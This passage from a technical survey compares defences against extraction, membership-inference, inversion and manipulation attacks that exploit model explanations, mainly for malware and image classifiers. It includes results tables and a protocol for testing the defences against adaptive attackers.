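Like smoothing, training for stability guards against manipulation but not against leakage, and it might even increase leakage. When the gradient changes slowly, one attribution describes the model's behaviour over a larger region of inputs, so an outsider may need fewer attributions to copy the model. No published work appears to test model extraction against detectors trained this way. Training for stability also doesn't limit the influence of any one training record, which requires private training.

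Capping the weights makes a short explanation less useful for evasion, but it can make the model easier to copy. An outsider has to learn six different weights to copy the original toy scanner, but only the cap, the six signs and the bias to copy the capped version. The guarantee holds even if the vendor publishes the whole model, because it depends on the size of the weights. The toy file scores 2.8 and no single change can take off more than 1.2, so evasion takes at least three changes.

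XSEC's explanations would reveal its masks. Features that belong to exactly the same masks always receive identical scores, so an outsider who collects explanations could work out which features the detector uses together. The masks show which features are worth testing and which ones the detector ignores, but not which values look malicious.

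## Testing the defences against an attacker who adapts

Researchers have tested these defences against different attackers, using different measures of success, so the results are hard to compare without a common test.

### How a fair test works

The first three steps below follow the reporting rules proposed by Oksuz and colleagues, who also call for tests against attackers who adapt:

1. Name the protected asset (the model, the training records, the explained file or the explanation that the analyst reads) and the way the attacker obtains explanations.
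2. Fix the attacker's outside data, knowledge of the model and number of queries.
3. Measure the success of the best attack without explanations, M₀, and with undefended explanations, M₁.
4. Switch on the defence, tell the attacker how it works, let the attacker change the attack, and measure its success again, M₂.

The share of the explanations' advantage that survives the defence is then

surviving share = (M₂ − M₀) / (M₁ − M₀)

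In Jeong and colleagues' face-reconstruction experiment, the recognition rate was 2.2% without explanations and 21.5% with undefended ones. Random noise lowered the rate to 15.6%, which left 69% of the attacker's gain from explanations, and GNIME lowered it to 3.3%, which left 6%. If a defence also changes the predictions, as private training does, the tester has to measure M₀ again with the defence on.

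Testers need to try several strong attacks and report the most successful, because a weak attack can make a useless defence look effective. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran a standard membership attack on undefended SmoothGrad explanations, and it caught 0.07% of members at a false-accusation rate of 0.1%, which is no better than guessing. After they changed how they trained the attack, it caught 10.38%. Switching the attacker's substitute model to a different type of network cut the catch rate for one explanation method from 16.08% to zero, but raised the rate for Integrated Gradients from 4.88% to 6.76%.

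Manipulation needs a different baseline, because the attacker doesn't have to see any explanations. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular explanation, from untargeted ones, which try to move the explanation more than a set amount from the original. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) measures a targeted attack by the share of the total attribution that falls on the features the attacker wants to highlight. In the toy file, the missing interface and version information account for (0.54 + 1.12) / 5.99, or 28%, of the total. A sensible baseline would be how much that share moves under random changes of the same size as the attacker's.

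Some attackers change the model instead of the file. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes attacks that retrain a model so that its explanations mislead while its predictions stay accurate. A limit on how much explanations vary between similar files does not protect against these attacks.

### Perturbing the explanations

*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (2023) presents an attack that doesn't require the attacker to have any images. A generator creates the queries, and the copy is trained to match both the model's predictions and its explanations. The defence in this test shifted the explanation's values slightly, modelled on a well-known method for fooling classifiers that moves every number by a small fixed step. Oksuz and colleagues report that this changed the attack's accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on photographs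 of house numbers and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10.

A small shift can visibly change an explanation but leave most of its structure intact. If the toy scanner shifted every SHAP value by 0.1, an outsider's estimates of the six weights would be off by at most 0.2, and all would keep the right sign.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks because it lacks M₀, the baseline needed to work out how much the explanations added. A defence can remove only that added advantage. In the separate DTMEA experiment, attributions added 9.25 points on CIFAR-10. If they added as much here, about 93% of the advantage survived the perturbation, but if they added only one point, the perturbation removed most of it. Oksuz and colleagues also note that the test doesn't cover an attacker who tries to undo the perturbation.

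### Protecting the scores but not the explanations

In *Please Tell Me More* (2024), Liu, Wu and colleagues tested MemGuard, the defence that distorts confidence scores, against an attack that uses an explanation to choose which parts of a picture to alter. The attack alters more and more of the picture and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. Confidence tends to fall faster for pictures from the training set.

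The result is an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of members the attack correctly identifies against the share of non-members it wrongly flags as members, as the attacker's threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. At an AUC of 0.88, the attack orders 88% of such pairs correctly. The table covers models trained on CIFAR-100.

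| Attack | AUC | Members caught at a false-accusation rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Older attacks that use predictions alone | 0.703–0.730 | 0.2–0.5% |
| New attack, no explanations | 0.935 | 3.9% |
| New attack, explanations from the attacker's substitute model | 0.915–0.931 | 2.2–3.7% |
| New attack, the target's own explanations | 0.932–0.940 | 4.3–5.2% |
| New attack, the target's own explanations, MemGuard on | 0.872–0.885 | 2.3–2.6% |

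MemGuard lowered the AUC by only 0.05 to 0.07, but it roughly halved the share of members that the attack identified at a low false-positive rate. The second change matters more to an attacker who wants to be sure about a few records. The attack still identified more than 20 times as many members as guessing would.

Liu and colleagues blame the unprotected attributions, but these are probably only part of the reason, because the attack did almost as well without explanations on the undefended model. They did not report results against MemGuard without explanations, so it is unknown how much of the attack's success there depended on them. Explanations helped the attack more on some other image datasets. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with ten classes, they raised the share of members identified from 0.5% to around 2%.

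### Switching explanations off

Two published accounts of the XaMEA extraction attack differ on how well it works when the service returns no explanations and attackers compute their own. Oksuz and colleagues write that these attackers kept part of the advantage, but *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the attack was equally accurate against models with and without explanations.

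*Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that reconstruct a private image from a model's prediction. When the service withholds explanations, the attacker trains a substitute model that produces them. A second network learns to predict the substitute's explanation from the target's prediction, and a third reconstructs the image from that prediction and the predicted explanation.

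On pictures of faces and handwritten digits, the guessed explanations worked slightly less well than the target's own, but much better than predictions alone. They multiplied the rate at which a classifier recognised the rebuilt pictures by up to 2.15. The target's own explanations multiplied it by 2.4 for a model that identifies celebrities and by up to 33 for a model that recognises emotions. The factor of 33 is so large partly because a few emotion scores contain little information about whose face it is. The guessed explanations still helped, though less, when the attacker trained on pictures unlike the target's.

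The attacker computes a guessed explanation from the prediction, so the guess can't contain anything about the picture that isn't already in the prediction or the attacker's own data. It probably helps by directing the reconstruction network to the parts of the picture that matter. The fair baseline for this defence is therefore the best attack with guessed explanations. That attack came close to the one with real explanations, so switching explanations off would have removed only a small part of the risk in most of these tests.

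This doesn't happen with every attack. In the CIFAR-100 table above, explanations from a substitute model did worse than no explanations. Zhao and colleagues' attack also reads the full list of class probabilities, so a scanner that prints only "malicious" or "clean" would give it much less information.

### Faithfulness, stability and leakage

An ideal explanation would match the model, stay the same when the file barely changes, and tell an outsider nothing useful. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, make the conflict between the first two explicit. They choose the explanation E that minimises a weighted sum, which in simplified form is

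Σ ‖E(x) − ∇f(x)‖² + λ Σ s(x, x′) × ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖²

The first sum measures unfaithfulness as the distance between the explanation and the model's gradient ∇f. The second measures instability by comparing the explanations of pairs of inputs, and s gives similar pairs more weight. The user sets λ.

Suppose two nearly identical files have gradients of 0 and 1 for some feature, as can happen on either side of a corner in a neural network, and s is 1. With λ = 0, the explanations are 0 and 1, which are faithful but unstable. With λ = 1, they are 0.33 and 0.67. With λ = 10, they are 0.48 and 0.52, which are stable but inaccurate for both files. Tadesse and colleagues also include terms for smoothness across related features and for brevity. They note that no explanation can be best on all four measures unless the model is linear.

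Faithfulness and stability are easiest to combine in linear models, which are also the easiest to copy. The toy scanner has the same gradient for every file, so an explanation that reports this gradient makes both sums zero but also reveals all six weights.

Faithfulness and stability conflict less when the instability comes from the explanation method. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, point out that an explanation can change faster than the model it describes. Taking more samples, for example, makes LIME more stable without making it less faithful. Tadesse and colleagues found that LIME and SmoothGrad don't reliably reach the best available trade-off, so a vendor may be able to improve one property without worsening the other.

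A vendor can also change the model. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation of a picture as a signal and measure its average frequency. Grainy explanations contain a lot of high frequencies, which methods such as SmoothGrad remove by explaining a smoother stand-in for the network. They define the explanation gap as the difference in average frequency between the explanations of the stand-in and of the real network.

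They then trained networks with rounded versions of the usual max(0, x) units. More rounding made the plain gradients smoother, without a stand-in. Their theory assumes that neighbouring inputs resemble each other, as pixels do. Neighbouring entries in a list of malware features are mostly unrelated, so the frequency measure would not transfer, but the idea of explaining the real model instead of a stand-in does.

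Whether a more faithful explanation leaks more depends on the attack. Liu and colleagues found that the explanation methods that best identified the important pixels also helped their membership attack most, with SmoothGrad first and VarGrad last. This holds for the share of members caught, which ranged only from 4.3% to 5.2%, but VarGrad and LIME scored slightly higher than the others by AUC. Oksuz and colleagues cite an extraction attack by Miura and colleagues in which SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were useful on two image datasets but less so on CIFAR-10, and conclude that extra detail raises the risk when it preserves the particular information an attack needs.

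Coarse explanations can therefore be faithful and still leak little. "Hiding code" correctly names the toy file's largest category, and with four categories the label reveals at most two bits. The label can still change abruptly when two categories are nearly tied, so it needs its own stability test.

### The defences side by side

"No test" in the table means that nobody appears to have published a test against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

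| Defence | Asset protected | Kind of guarantee | Strongest adaptive test | Cost to the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching explanations off | Model, explained file | None | Attackers who derived explanations kept between none and nearly all of the advantage (images) | No reasons |
| Top-k lists, category labels | Model | None | No test | Probably small in triage and large in threat hunting |
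| FaithfulDefense | Model's rules | Reasons are true, but no limit on leakage | Copies usually worse, sometimes slightly better after 1,000 queries (credit data) | Conditions that played no part in the verdict |
| Small perturbations | Model | None | No test; one attack changed by at most 0.65 points | Not measured |
| Private training | Training records | Differential privacy | Guarantee covers every attacker, but is weak at common budgets | Less accurate verdicts |
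| Private local explanations | Records used to build the explanation | Differential privacy | Guarantee covers every attacker | Reused answers may miss a new feature |
| Clipping, masking and noise | Training records | None | No test beyond the attack used for tuning | Faithfulness not measured |
| GNIME | Explained file | None | 6% of the advantage survived (faces) | Altered explanations; no malware version |
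| XRand | Ranking of the top features | Differential privacy, weaker than stated | No test | Not measured for short lists |
| MemGuard | Training records, through the scores | None | AUC of 0.872–0.885 (images) | Distorted confidence scores |
| Query limits | Model | None | No test | Heavy users run out of lookups |
| Blacklight and similar monitors | Verdicts | None | At least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more | False alarms |
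| MalProtect | Verdicts | None | No significant rise in evasion (Android, fixed attack plan) | False verdicts without honest reasons |
| Smoothed, certified attributions | Analyst's explanation | Certificate | Certificate covers every change within its limit (images, text) | Slower, often less faithful |
| Attribution regularisation | Analyst's explanation | None | 66–74% of the top pixels kept their place (images) | Lower accuracy |
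| XSEC | Analyst's explanation | None | Similarity of 0.754 after attack (phishing) | More false alarms |
| Capped weights (Sec-SVM) | Verdicts | Minimum number of feature changes | Every altered app evaded detection | Less informative short lists |

Two of the formal guarantees protect records, one protects a ranking, one protects the analyst's explanation and one protects the verdict. None keeps the model secret, which is what a public scanner puts at risk when it explains its verdicts.

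### Combining defences

Combining defences works well when they block different attacks. Private training protects the training records, and access controls on stored reports protect customers' files, so a vendor can use both without one weakening the other. Combining defences helps much less when they share a weakness, as with query limits and per-account monitoring, which both fail against an attacker with enough accounts.

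Some pairs of defences work against each other. A certificate limits how far the computed attribution can move. If the service then adds privacy noise before publishing, the order of the list can change, so the certificate no longer covers what the analyst reads.

A more promising combination is category labels, stored noisy answers and query monitoring. Suppose the toy scanner adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to its category totals, reports the largest category and stores the answer. Hiding code (2.13) would then rank above persistence (1.80) only 58% of the time, and storing the answer would make a wrong label permanent. The noise gives a privacy budget of 8, which guarantees almost no privacy. The label alone already reveals very little, so the noise does more harm than good here.

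Storing labels without adding noise may be more useful. An outsider could learn the relative size of two categories by altering a file slightly until the label changes. If the monitor recognises the new file as a near-copy of an earlier one, the service can hide the change by returning the earlier label. A repeated label looks like an ordinary answer, so it reveals less about the monitor than a rejection would. The service would still have to compute a new verdict for each file, or an attacker could submit a harmless program first and then get the same verdict for a malicious near-copy. The analyst would sometimes read an outdated label, and the monitor would miss an attacker who makes large changes.

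Few researchers have tested any combination of defences. Ben Hmida and colleagues tried their three changes to finished attributions in every order, using pictures of traffic signs. The table gives their results for simple gradient maps. A fall in sensitivity means a more stable explanation.

| Changes applied | Members caught | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.48% | – |
| Clipping | 1.72% | −10% |
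| Masking | 0.00% | +114% |
| Noise | 0.13% | −88% |
| Clipping, masking, then noise | 0.00% | −89% |

Noise alone did nearly as well as all three changes together, and for another explanation method it did slightly better, with 0.00% against 0.13%. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think that combining the three changes works better than using noise alone.

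In the other combined test, on images, Feng and colleagues' attacks still succeeded most of the time against two query monitors at once. In the closest test on security data, Rashid and Such placed MalProtect in front of six malware classifiers that already had other defences. Their test measured evasion and did not involve explanations for users. No published experiment appears to have combined defences for explanations on a malware, intrusion or email classifier and then let an attacker adapt. Testing labels, stored answers and monitoring in this way would require eight versions of one detector, covering each defence alone, each pair, all three and none, with a newly trained attack on each.
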